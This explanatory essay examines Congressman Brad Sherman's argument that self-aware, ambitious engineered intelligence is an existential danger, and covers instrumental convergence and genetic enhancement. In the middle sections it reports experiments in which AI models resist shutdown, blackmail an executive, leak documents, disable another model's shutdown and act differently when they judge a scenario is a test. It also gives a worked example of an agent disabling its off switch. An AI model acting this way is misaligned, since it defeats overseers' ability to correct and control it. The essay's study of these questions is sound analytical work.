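# Brad Sherman on engineered intelligence, ambition and self-awareness

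## Who Brad Sherman is and what the argument says

Brad Sherman is a Democrat who has represented part of Los Angeles in the US House of Representatives since January 1997. Since 2000 he has argued that the gravest danger facing humanity is a human-made intelligence that exceeds human ability, knows that it exists and wants to survive. He calls this "engineered intelligence", a term he uses for both computers and genetically engineered beings. He first raised the subject in Congress about 22 years before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention.

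Sherman trained as a lawyer and an accountant, and most of his work in Congress has had nothing to do with AI. But he has sat on the House Science Committee, and he takes his early forecasts from experts who testified before it. His favourite comparison comes from his time chairing a House subcommittee on nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear and biological weapons from spreading. In the Congress now ending, he sits on the Financial Services and Foreign Affairs committees.

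He won another term in November 2026 against Larry Thompson, the Republican attorney and film producer who had advanced with him from the primary, according to JNS's *Sherman advances in California primary, defeats J Street-backed challenger*. Democrats won 48 of California's 52 House seats (Miller, 2026, *5 races that changed the face of California’s congressional delegation*) and 258 nationally, with six races still undecided (Soifer, 2026, *History Made in the Midterms*). Sherman will therefore return in January 2027 as a member of the majority, which chairs the committees and decides what reaches the floor.

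### The argument, step by step

Sherman's fullest statement of the argument is *Engineered Intelligence: Creating a Successor Species* (Sherman 2007), a keynote address to the World Healthcare Innovation and Technology Conference. He delivered it on December 10, 2007 and updated it in October 2013, though the web page also bears the date February 5, 2007, ten months before the conference. The updated text cites a magazine essay from spring 2008 and places a 1913 speech a hundred years in the past. The address is therefore better evidence of the position he was content to keep than of what he thought in 2007. He submitted almost the same words to the House Science Committee on May 17, 2019, also under the title *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman 2019).

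Sherman was entertaining a conference audience, with film references and jokes, and did not number his points. In order, they are these:

1. Two groups of engineers are approaching intelligence above the human level. Computer engineers work with chips and bio-engineers with DNA. For the computers, Sherman relies on a Science Committee hearing of April 2003, where by his account the experts agreed that a machine would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years.
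2. Intelligence gives dominance. The most intelligent species on the planet ends up in charge of it, and the previous holder of that title, the Neanderthals, did not do well out of the change.
3. The danger comes when intelligence is joined to self-awareness and ambition. A brilliant machine with no interest in its own survival is no rival to anyone.
4. DNA has ambition already, and computers may never have it. Organisms that did not try to survive and replicate died out. Computers have no such ancestry.
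5. The benefits arrive before the dangers, so society will put off thinking about the dangers until they are present.

Sherman concludes from this that people should plan early. He is confident that planning could give people useful supercomputers and bio-engineering "without creating new levels of intelligence". People could then pause and decide whether they want any new intelligent species.

That last phrase is a joke, but the openness behind it is real. The address is less hostile than its subtitle might suggest to a successor species, meaning engineered beings that would replace humans as the dominant species. Sherman ends by quoting the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes on humanity as a grub preparing a chamber for a winged thing it has never seen, and says he doesn't know "whether to cry or rejoice". He cut that admission from the 2019 version, and by 2023 he was telling the House that he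 was "rooting for team human". In the address, he mainly argues that a change this large deserves a decision, which a reader can accept without having made up their mind about the successors.

The claim that intelligence gives dominance needs some account of how a computer, which has no limbs, would get its power. Sherman acknowledges the objection that an intelligent and malevolent computer is still in a box, but replies that some people would "sell hands to the Beelzebub, in return for a good stock tip". This reply is stronger than it looks, because it requires only an owner who expects to profit from connecting the machine to the world, not a theory of how the machine might break out. The claim itself is weaker, because Sherman's evidence concerns species, which build up their power across many minds and many generations. He doesn't discuss how far one very clever machine could get alone.

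The argument depends most on the contrast between DNA and computers. If it holds, what bio-engineers create will have ambition whether they want it or not, while computer engineers have a choice. Sherman therefore urged DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, to make computers as useful as possible "while avoiding self-awareness, or at least ambition". The words "or at least" show that he would prefer computers to have neither property but could accept one that was self-aware but not ambitious.

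In the address, Sherman says he used to see a contest between the two groups of engineers, in which the last decision humans made would be whether their successors were carbon-based or silicon-based. He then came to expect mixtures: people with intelligence-boosting drugs, DNA enhancements, computer-chip implants, or all three. Such a being would have the survival instinct of an animal and some of the intelligence of a machine, so the idea that computers may lack ambition would offer no reassurance about it. Sherman does not draw this conclusion, and in 2023 he went back to describing a race.

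### What Sherman means by his terms

In practice, Sherman uses "engineered intelligence" in the address for what the two groups of engineers might produce, which is intelligence above the human level, made by whichever route, although the term literally refers there to the engineers' efforts. He does not say how to measure "above the human level". The address relies on the Turing test, in which a person exchanges text messages with a human and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In *Issues of the Day*, a House floor speech of April 28, 2023, Sherman (2023) told colleagues that AI had now met the test but had cheated by drawing on the whole internet for its replies. He called for a new test but did not propose one.

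Sherman doesn't define self-awareness in the address. In the 2023 speech he described an AI "aware that it exists", and aware that it exists on a planet with things outside itself that can be affected. A machine could know all this without feeling anything, and Sherman doesn't say whether he means to require conscious experience too. Anyone who wanted to monitor machines for self-awareness would have to settle this, because researchers can check what a system knows about its own situation but have no agreed test for whether it has experiences.

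Sherman defines ambition more carefully than his other terms. He says being ambitious means "possessing a survival instinct together with a desire to affect the environment" in order "to ensure survival", and "usually a desire to propagate or expand". The first two elements are essential. The third is only typical, and Sherman has weakened it over time, from "usually" in the address to "often" in the 2019 statement and "perhaps" in the 2023 speech. This change is sensible, because a machine that never copied itself could still resist people trying to switch it off.

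Sherman's definition of ambition is also narrower than the everyday one. A person can be ambitious for money, office, or a cause worth dying for, but Sherman's definition centres on survival. A machine that did enormous damage in pursuit of some other goal, with no instinct for self-preservation, would not obviously count as ambitious under his definition.

Sherman also distinguishes tools, which serve their users' aims, from creatures, which have aims of their own. In 2023 he classed AI as a tool "for now", along with writing, fire, jet travel and the internet. On his definitions, ambition would make a machine a creature. Self-awareness alone would give it knowledge of itself but no particular reason to act on that knowledge. In the 2023 speech, Sherman also adds "volition", which he explains only as will.

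### The harms Sherman ranks lower

Most political argument about AI concerns what people will do with it, or what it will do to them by mistake. In the 2023 speech, Sherman predicted that "evil men and women" would use AI because it is powerful, and that its users would invade privacy and refuse loans to people who ought to get them. He said people had faced issues of this kind for a hundred years, as one technology after another intruded on privacy or led to discrimination in some financial transaction. He focused instead on the second half of the century and problems "far beyond that".

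Sherman does not mention unemployment in the speech. An extension of his argument would presumably put it with the familiar harms, since machines have been taking over people's work for much longer than a century.

He places an existential risk above all these. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A disaster that kills millions is not existential if humanity can later recover. Sherman uses the idea more loosely. In the address he speaks of technologies that pose "an existential threat to humankind", and in 2023 he told the House that a self-aware and ambitious AI would carry risks "beyond the apocalypse".

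The ranking has a reasonable basis. Legislatures have long experience with privacy and lending, and they can correct a bad law after seeing its results. If humans lost their place as the dominant species, which would be unprecedented, there might be no legislature left to correct the mistake. Unjust loan decisions, then, are a familiar harm and also a mostly recoverable one.

Sherman's distinction between tools and ambitious machines works less well for misuse. He counts biological weapons among the existential threats. If someone used an AI with no ambition to help design a pathogen, the AI would be a tool in the hands of an evil person, which is the sort of problem he expects society to manage ("We will be able to deal with that tool"). But the result could be a catastrophe of the size he reserves for ambitious machines. One can agree with Sherman that an ambitious machine would be a new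 kind of danger and still think he has dismissed this older kind too quickly.

### Why the comparison is always with nuclear weapons

Early in the address Sherman calls engineered intelligence "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". He had chaired the subcommittee on nonproliferation, so he was ranking it above a danger that had been his own responsibility. He describes nuclear and biological weapons as "the only other technologies" that threaten humankind's existence. Of the three, engineered intelligence worried him most, though it had no subcommittee.

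He also uses nuclear history as a lesson in timing. On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a nuclear weapon was possible. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. The public had no part in any deliberation during those six years because the government was building the bomb in secret. Sherman thought people would have "far more than six years to consider the implications" of engineered intelligence, provided they did not waste the time.

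The order of events also differs. Sherman says society saw the destructive power of nuclear technology first, and only afterwards the prospect of nuclear power and nuclear medicine. Hiroshima had made the danger obvious. With computing and DNA research, he expected undeniable benefits to arrive gradually and "long before the problematic possibilities". In biology, he expected the first uses to be cures for disease, with enhancement coming later. Patients or customers would be waiting for each advance, and there might never be a single moment that alarmed everyone.

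So under this comparison there is more time, but the usual reason for using that time is missing. Sherman feared that philosophers, ethicists and everyone else would ignore the issues until the issues "actually present themselves", when a few years of thought would not be enough. In 2023 he told the House, "We have squandered at least 23 years," counting from his own first speech on the subject. He is hardly a neutral judge of whether people should have listened to him sooner, but he had made a definite prediction in public well beforehand.

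Sherman's claim in the address that the introduction of engineered intelligence will be "gradual, not explosive" is more doubtful. A few paragraphs earlier, he describes intelligent computers as useful tools for creating still more intelligent computers, which he calls a positive feedback loop. Such a loop could make the final stretch very fast, even after decades of slow progress. Sherman never reconciles the two passages. If the loop were fast, the time between a clear warning and the arrival of a superhuman machine could be shorter than the time Roosevelt had.

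## Can a machine be intelligent without wanting to survive?

Sherman's hopes for computers come from his observation that machines, unlike animals, don't seem to care whether they survive. In the 2007 address, he compared his washing machine, which doesn't seem to care whether he turns it off, with his pet mouse, which does. In the 2023 floor speech, he contrasted a cockroach with the largest computer anyone could find. He said that if you told the computer you planned to unplug it, break it up and sell the parts, it would help you calculate the price. In *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*, the text of a speech to graduates, Sherman (2026) described a mind that doesn't care whether it continues to exist, drawing on what he called a gross oversimplification of Zen Buddhism. He said AI might turn out like that and "remain a tool and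 not become a creature".

The washing machine proves little, since nobody thinks it is intelligent. The 2023 example is better because a computer that can price its own components presumably has some grasp of what is about to happen to it, and it helps anyway. Sherman has never treated this as a guarantee, and in 2026 he told the graduates only that "we may luck out".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the underlying idea the "orthogonality thesis". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A brilliant AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom also grants that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival. So Bostrom, one of the main theorists of AI catastrophe, agrees with Sherman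 about the washing machine but doesn't find the point reassuring.

### How an ordinary goal gives a reason to survive

On a web page dated ten days before Sherman's keynote, Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless designers deliberately counteracted those tendencies. In a March 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. Because it can't play chess once it is switched off, it will try to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a fear of death.

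Bostrom calls the general pattern "instrumental convergence", meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including survival. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He points out that most people with plans have a reason to fill in tax returns, though people have no drive to do it.

A small example shows how little the argument needs. Suppose an agent has ten tasks left, each worth 1 to it, and there is a 30% chance that its operators will shut it down after the fifth. If it does nothing about this, it completes five tasks for certain and the other five with probability 0.7:

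5 + (0.7 × 5) = 8.5

Now suppose the machine can disable the off switch, but doing so takes as long as one task. If it does, it is certain to complete nine tasks. Since 9 is more than the expected 8.5, it disables the switch, even though the calculation gives no value to its own survival.

By the same arithmetic, the agent gains from interfering with the switch only if the chance of shutdown is above 20%, because interfering saves five tasks multiplied by that chance but gives up one task. An agent that also counted defying its operators as a loss of more than half a task would accept the 30% risk and carry on working.

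Much of the philosophical dispute concerns that last possibility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so showing that survival helps with one goal doesn't show that it helps with the whole set. An argument about existential risk also has to cover the particular situations in which the agent's actions would cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

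Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, while an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences. In the example above, this amounts to setting the penalty for defiance at zero. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when its owner asks. Likewise, an agent might prefer to keep working but prefer to stop once someone tells it to.

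The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a more practical objection in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), which is that a person sent to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start by accumulating the world's resources and making sure nobody can interfere. That is true, partly because preventing interference with a small errand takes more effort than it saves. The example is less reassuring for a machine with a long project and a real chance of being interrupted.

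Gallow takes a middle position in *Instrumental Divergence*. He assumes that an agent's desires are random and asks what instrumental rationality would add. He finds biases, which are weaker than a drive that almost every system shares. They include a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping the desires the agent already has.

This shows that a machine can be indifferent to its own existence and still resist shutdown, though not that a future machine will fight for its life. Sherman's examples treat wanting to survive and resisting shutdown as the same thing. They also test for the wrong thing by asking whether a machine would protect its own hardware. Bostrom thinks an advanced agent might care little about preserving any particular machine and a great deal about preserving its goals, because software can copy itself. Such an agent could willingly help Sherman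 sell the computer for parts if another copy were running elsewhere.

### The evolutionary objection

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun share Sherman's premise that survival instincts come from natural selection, but they draw a much more optimistic conclusion from it. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, they point out that AI systems have never been through natural selection. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together among our primate ancestors, and that intelligence no more produces that urge than horns do. They go further than Sherman in maintaining that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command".

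Zador and LeCun's argument works against the idea that a clever computer will develop the instincts of an ape, but it doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot has no instincts. They themselves define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal", and a goal is enough to give the robot a reason to survive. Quanta Magazine asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, whether Anthropic's Claude models have a survival instinct. He replied that an intelligent agent that can create subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

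The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo makes a deeper version of the evolutionary objection, also in Quanta Magazine. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself and dies if it fails, so things matter to it. A language model's words have no effect on whether the model stays intact. Di Paolo thinks a machine would care about surviving only if it were organised like a living body, with parts that depend on one another and can fail. Such a machine would put its survival ahead of its owner's requests. For example, it might ask to postpone a job until tomorrow because it was overheating.

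Di Paolo may well be right about what caring requires, but his account concerns why a system would value its existence for its own sake. An off switch that no longer works is a problem for the operator whether or not the machine cares in that sense. The essay's conclusion that self-preservation "can't be a subgoal" doesn't follow unless "self-preservation" means only the kind that cells have.

Dan Hendrycks, another writer on AI risk, disputes a different part of the objection. He believes competition between AI developers is already subjecting AI systems to natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry counters in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* that the process looks more like the domestication of animals, because people decide which systems "reproduce" and choose cooperative, obedient ones. Domestication seems the better description of a market in which customers can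 drop a product that misbehaves. But customers also choose products that finish the job, and selection for persistence could conflict with selection for obedience.

### What self-awareness adds

Sherman usually mentions self-awareness alongside ambition. The term "self-awareness" has at least three senses. It can mean conscious experience, where being the system feels like something. It can mean having a self-model, which is information about itself that a system uses in planning, such as what it can do and what would stop it. It can also mean situational awareness, which is knowledge of its present circumstances, for instance that it is a language model and that someone is testing it.

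In 2023, Sherman described an AI aware that it exists among things it can affect. This description best fits a self-model. The agent with ten tasks also needs a self-model, though only a small one, to predict that shutdown would end its work. Omohundro expects nearly every capable system to study itself closely, because otherwise it could damage its own goals while trying to improve itself.

None of this requires the machine to be conscious. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. An unconscious chess robot can meet that definition, and it can block its off switch for the same reason a conscious one would. Most arguments for existential risk from AI don't depend on consciousness either. Consciousness would matter a great deal to how people ought to treat the machine,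 but someone certain that no computer will ever feel anything could still accept every step of the worked example.

Sherman blurs the point when he cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As he summarises it, a self-aware and self-directed AI will find humanity "annoying and threatening" and dispose of us quickly. "Threatening" fits the instrumental argument, since people can shut the machine down, but "annoying" implies an emotion that isn't part of that argument. In Omohundro's version, a system takes resources because they are useful for almost any goal, and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts.

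### The box and the feedback loop

A machine with a reason to resist still needs a way to do so. Sherman's reply to the "in a box" objection was that someone would sell the machine hands or, in the 2026 speech, humanity itself. Omohundro argues instead that the machine would get itself out, because an intelligent system will treat any barrier between it and its goal as a problem to solve.

So far, events have fit Sherman's version better. In a well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep robots out, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. But according to Quanta Magazine, the transcripts show that researchers told the model to hire someone, supplied a false name and a credit card, and dealt with TaskRabbit on its behalf. The episode is better evidence that people will help a machine act than that a machine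 can break free. Businesses now routinely and willingly give AI agents email accounts and coding tools because an agent without them isn't much use.

Sherman expects the feedback loop to come from people using intelligent computers as tools to build more intelligent ones, while Omohundro expects a system to improve itself because better algorithms now mean better results for the rest of its existence. Sherman's loop can run without any ambition in the machine, as long as engineers want a better product. But it could weaken one of the two advantages he claimed for humanity in 2023, which were that machines have no ambition to begin with and that people are designing the AI and may understand what they are doing. The loop could weaken the second advantage because the more of the design work computers do, the harder it becomes for people to know what goals the next machine will have.

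### Do the strongest computers mind being unplugged?

Since 2025 researchers have been testing versions of Sherman's question on real models, usually while the model has a task to finish. In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Each model ran a command to fetch the next problem. Partway through, the researchers warned each model that the next use of the command would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

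An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and they stopped resisting, even when told that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad concludes that most of the problem came from one model and from unclear instructions, and that no model in the experiment could have done serious harm.

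That is a fair reading, and it counts against a survival instinct, because models that valued their own existence should have evaded shutdown more when told they would be replaced. It counts less against instrumental convergence. A model that evades shutdown to finish its maths problems, and stops evading it once someone ranks shutdown above the maths, is behaving much like the agent with ten tasks. People still dispute whether one sentence will always be enough to set that ranking, including for machines on longer projects with less supervision.

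In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a test of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with a goal they had given it. In a separate scenario, they guaranteed that the model would not be replaced and gave it a chance to leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared its goal.

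| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

GPT-4.1 is the most awkward case for Sherman. When it faced only replacement by a model with the same goals, it showed no more survival instinct than his washing machine. When it was safe from replacement but had a goal at stake, it leaked the documents almost every time, so a test for survival instinct would not have detected this risk.

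Claude Opus 4 looks more like the mouse, since it usually used blackmail even when its replacement had identical goals. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that losing them would hurt the company, or questioned what the executive had written about the new system. Anthropic suspects a mixture of motives. Its researchers had also repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make harmful behaviour by two Claude models more likely, and had ruled out the honest alternatives. When the models faced neither a threat nor a goal conflict, none blackmailed anyone and there was one leak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive, but finds that it cannot yet separate a real tendency from a reaction to the way researchers built the scenario.

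Whether a model acts to preserve itself depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. Hinton has told audiences about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced, but Quanta Magazine reports that, in the transcripts, the researchers had ordered it to achieve its goal "at all cost". Companies hardly ever put such language in prompts, and Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing without it.

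The same article describes an experiment that used no language emphasising goals, in which researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw models protect other models. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had previously had friendly dealings. The researchers suggested that models may have picked up the human habit of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune (2026)). Sherman's definition of ambition concerns a machine's own survival, so it does not cover protecting other models.

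*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and least contrived of these studies. It took records of half-finished programming and computer tasks, inserted a request to stop, and gave the model a way to check that the request came from its real operator. Across 63,000 tests on seven models, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time overall, depending on the collection of tasks. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on one collection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

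When the models gave reasons for carrying on, they mostly wrote that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first, or that they had nearly finished. One model, warned that it had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text to read and write) and must stop, replied that it needed to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out. Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be the real one, and many responses included no reason. Still, this looks much more like diligence about finishing a task than an attempt to survive.

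When the models could not check who had sent the request, Fable 5's rate of non-compliance on one collection rose from zero to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Some of that caution is useful, because an owner would not want a machine that any stranger could halt by typing a sentence into a spreadsheet. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in the files that models read as they worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one.

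The strongest computers usually do accept being unplugged, as Sherman says, but it is hard to know whether they would behave the same way if the threat were real. In 2023 Sherman shrewdly suggested monitoring AI for awareness that people are monitoring it. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting in the blackmail scenario, whether the situation was a test. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it had stated that the situation was real and 6.5% when it had stated that it was a test. The gap is hard to interpret because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. A computer asked Sherman's question might likewise help to price its parts because it has worked out that nobody is really selling them.

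## Why Sherman counts genetic engineering as an equal danger

Sherman allows that computers might never care whether they exist, but he makes no such allowance for anything engineers build from DNA. In 2026 he told UCLA graduates that whatever genetic engineers produce will be a creature, because four billion years of evolution have left DNA "inherently ambitious".

Organisms with no urge to survive died out, so Sherman is right that an engineer who begins with DNA begins with a survival instinct. But natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, which is not quite ambition in his sense. A worker bee, for example, will die defending its hive. Breeders can also change what an animal wants. In a House speech on June 6, 2000 (Congressional Record, 2000), Sherman pointed out that people had bred dogs to be "friendly, docile, and obedient". A sheepdog has aims of its own and doesn't want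 to be hurt, yet a shepherd still finds it an excellent tool. DNA more or less guarantees a being that minds dying, but whether it also tries to run things depends on its particular genes and its upbringing, and engineers could influence both.

### From the law school test to the post-human

Sherman usually illustrates the danger with a very large mammal. In the 2007 address, he imagined bio-engineers starting with human DNA and producing a 2,000-pound animal with a 300-pound brain that could beat his listeners' grandchildren on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. By 2023 he was describing a 1,000-pound animal with a 100-pound brain, and in 2026 he put the brain at 90 pounds.

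Sherman's joke helps an audience picture a rival with a lawyer's reasoning and an animal's will to live, but its biology is shaky. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 17 pounds and a human's about three, yet the whale is not obviously better at reasoning. A lone giant would also need years of teaching, and it would be outnumbered by several billion people who could anticipate the threat.

The sequence Sherman expects, in which cures lead to enhancement, is more plausible than the animal. In 2026 he called its stages the repaired human, the enhanced human (or designer baby) and the post-human. This sequence could produce a new species without anyone deciding to create one, because parents would only have to want a little more for their child than the previous parents got.

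Sherman also worries about engineered beings that are less capable than people, or more obedient. In his first speech on the subject, in the Congressional Record (2000) for May 17, he imagined an animal smarter than a guide dog but less self-aware than a person, and wondered whether it would be "an engineered slave race" or just a better dog. Three weeks later he suggested that people who would recoil from a servile race made from human DNA might tolerate one made from a dog's or an ape's. By 2023 he was calling this a side issue, though he named Kim Jong-un as a leader who might want submissive humans.

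In this worry, the engineered beings are the victims. It is also in tension with the claim about ambition, because it assumes that engineers could breed much of the ambition out. Both can be true if breeding can produce obedience but can't easily remove the survival instinct, which is roughly what the history of dogs suggests.

### What happened to the Neanderthals

Sherman nearly always cites the Neanderthals to support his claim that intelligence gives dominance. In the address he says a new, higher level of intelligence arose about 50,000 years ago, when our ancestors met them. But our species is roughly 300,000 years old. Around 50,000 years ago, modern humans were mainly spreading into places where Neanderthals already lived.

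The Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, and researchers still disagree about why. Possible causes include competition with modern humans, unstable climates, and the Neanderthals' small, scattered and inbred populations, which chance events could have wiped out. It is also unclear whether modern humans were individually cleverer. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, used fire and made sophisticated tools. Larger numbers and wider social networks might have given modern humans the advantage even if they were no more intelligent.

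The two groups also had children together. Most people with ancestry outside Africa carry around 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA, so the losers in Sherman's story are also among their ancestors. Sherman came closer to describing this mixed relationship in April 2003, at the House Science Committee hearing *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). He imagined a Neanderthal looking at an early modern human and asking, "Is that us?", and wondered whether the next intelligence would be our offspring, our competitor or "a bit of both".

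This makes the Neanderthal analogy a better guide to engineered people than to machines. Enhanced humans would want the same food, homes, jobs and partners as everyone else. Over many generations, they might displace ordinary people, marry them, or both. A computer needs electricity and land, but it can copy itself without waiting for a child to grow up. It also can't have children with humans, so the one comfort in the Neanderthal story, that Neanderthals left descendants among the people who replaced them, doesn't apply to AI.

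### The hearing of June 2008

By 2008 Sherman had been waiting for a foreign policy scholar to make engineered intelligence relevant to his nonproliferation subcommittee. Jamie Metzl of the Asia Society did so with an article proposing controls on genetic technology modeled on the 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Sherman called a hearing for June 19, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the transcript as *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008).

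Sherman argued that any international controls on genetic engineering would probably have to come before the technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came some 25 years after Hiroshima, and he doubted that the world would have that long once someone had used genetic technology to dramatic effect. He expected building a consensus to take at least a decade. He did not think scientists' morals would be enough protection, since North Korea had built a nuclear weapon.

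Metzl thought competition would drive the technology forward. A country that disapproved of genetic enhancement could do nothing and fall behind, join in, try to coerce the others, or negotiate. He preferred to negotiate a treaty under which advanced countries would share basic genetic science with countries that accepted common rules. A country that allowed violations could lose some of the benefits, and experts would regularly revise the list of abuses. But he thought it was too early to start drafting the treaty, and he admitted that private groups might evade the rules by working from ships in international waters.

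Richard Hayes, whose Center for Genetics and Society campaigned for regulation, was more hopeful because he thought much of the consensus already existed. Hayes (2008) reported in *Is There an Emerging International Consensus* that 83% of the 30 mostly rich countries in the OECD had banned germline modification, which changes eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that later generations inherit. No country he surveyed had explicitly approved it. Worldwide, though, only 44 of 192 countries had banned it, and most had no policy.

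Nigel Cameron, who ran a think tank on emerging technologies, doubted that the consensus would last. Clinics can already help couples avoid passing on a disease by testing embryos and discarding the affected ones, but many people object to that on principle. Cameron expected these objectors to press for editing embryos instead, which would introduce germline modification as the less controversial choice. His main concern was connecting brains to computers, which he thought might be the most important question of the century.

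Paul Billings, a physician and geneticist, supported a ban on germline modification but thought that most attempts at enhancement would fail. He mentioned genetically altered laboratory animals that ran mazes faster but were "rather unhappy lab animals in other ways". He told Sherman that another country's new gun was probably a much bigger threat to American lives. Sherman replied that the Armed Services Committee was already dealing with guns.

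Ed Royce, the senior Republican, agreed that the danger was grave but doubted the remedy. He thought consensus would be harder to reach than it had been for the NPT, which was already weakening, and that enforcement might be impossible. He also asked whether the United States would want an international committee overseeing its science.

Sherman then found a problem with the model himself. He said the guards at Fort Knox don't let people get within eight inches of the gold and then rely on the law to stop them from grabbing it. He wanted a treaty that kept countries well back from the forbidden uses. Metzl answered that a treaty could restrict applications but not research, because "knowledge will find a way" and scientists would truthfully say they were working on disease. Sherman said this scared him a little.

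He also noticed that the NPT allows five countries things it denies to the rest. A genetic treaty that treated all members alike might have to deny them any technology that couldn't be trusted to every government. Nobody at the hearing solved either problem. A nuclear inspector can at least look for enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make, while a laboratory that enhances embryos might look much like one that treats infertility. Royce's doubts have held up well, but in 2026 Sherman was still recommending the NPT to graduates as a possible model.

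### How close the engineers are

Human generations are long, so an embryo that a couple selects at the end of 2026 won't reach the usual age for the LSAT until the late 2040s. Sherman conceded in 2023 that AI was ahead of genetic engineering because it progresses at the speed of computing.

Intelligence also depends on very many genes, each with a tiny effect. Hayes told the 2008 hearing that clinics could hardly select for such traits, because they struggled to test an embryo for more than one or two genes at a time. Sherman replied that scientists were already looking for two or three genes, and his view on this point proved more accurate. Researchers can now add up thousands of small genetic effects into a single score. By 2025 companies in the United States were selling prospective parents embryo rankings that included predicted intelligence.

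The gains are modest so far. Suppose a score accounts for 10% of the variation in IQ, and a couple picks the highest-scoring of ten embryos. The standard deviation of IQ, a measure of its spread, is 15 points. Scores among siblings spread about 0.71 times as widely as in the whole population, and the best of ten typically stands 1.54 standard deviations above the average. The expected gain over choosing at random is then:

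15 × √0.10 × 0.71 × 1.54 ≈ 5 points

Parents might welcome a gain of five IQ points, but a gain that small is far from producing a successor species. Embryo selection is limited to the embryos that two parents produce.

Advocates of much larger gains want to repeat the process through iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would grow eggs and sperm from the best embryo's cells, combine them with others to make new embryos, and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) reports that this could in theory push IQs into the 300s or higher. But IQ scores compare people with one another, so a figure of 300 has no clear meaning, and nobody knows whether genetic effects would keep adding up so far beyond any person who has ever lived. The data, which *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*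 describes as seven billion natural experiments, include no such mind.

Gene editing has advanced mostly at the stage Sherman calls repair. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug that researchers had designed for that one child's metabolic disease. The drug targeted the liver, so it was not germline editing. Germline editing has also produced children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. Editing for intelligence would be much harder because it would require safely changing many genes at once.

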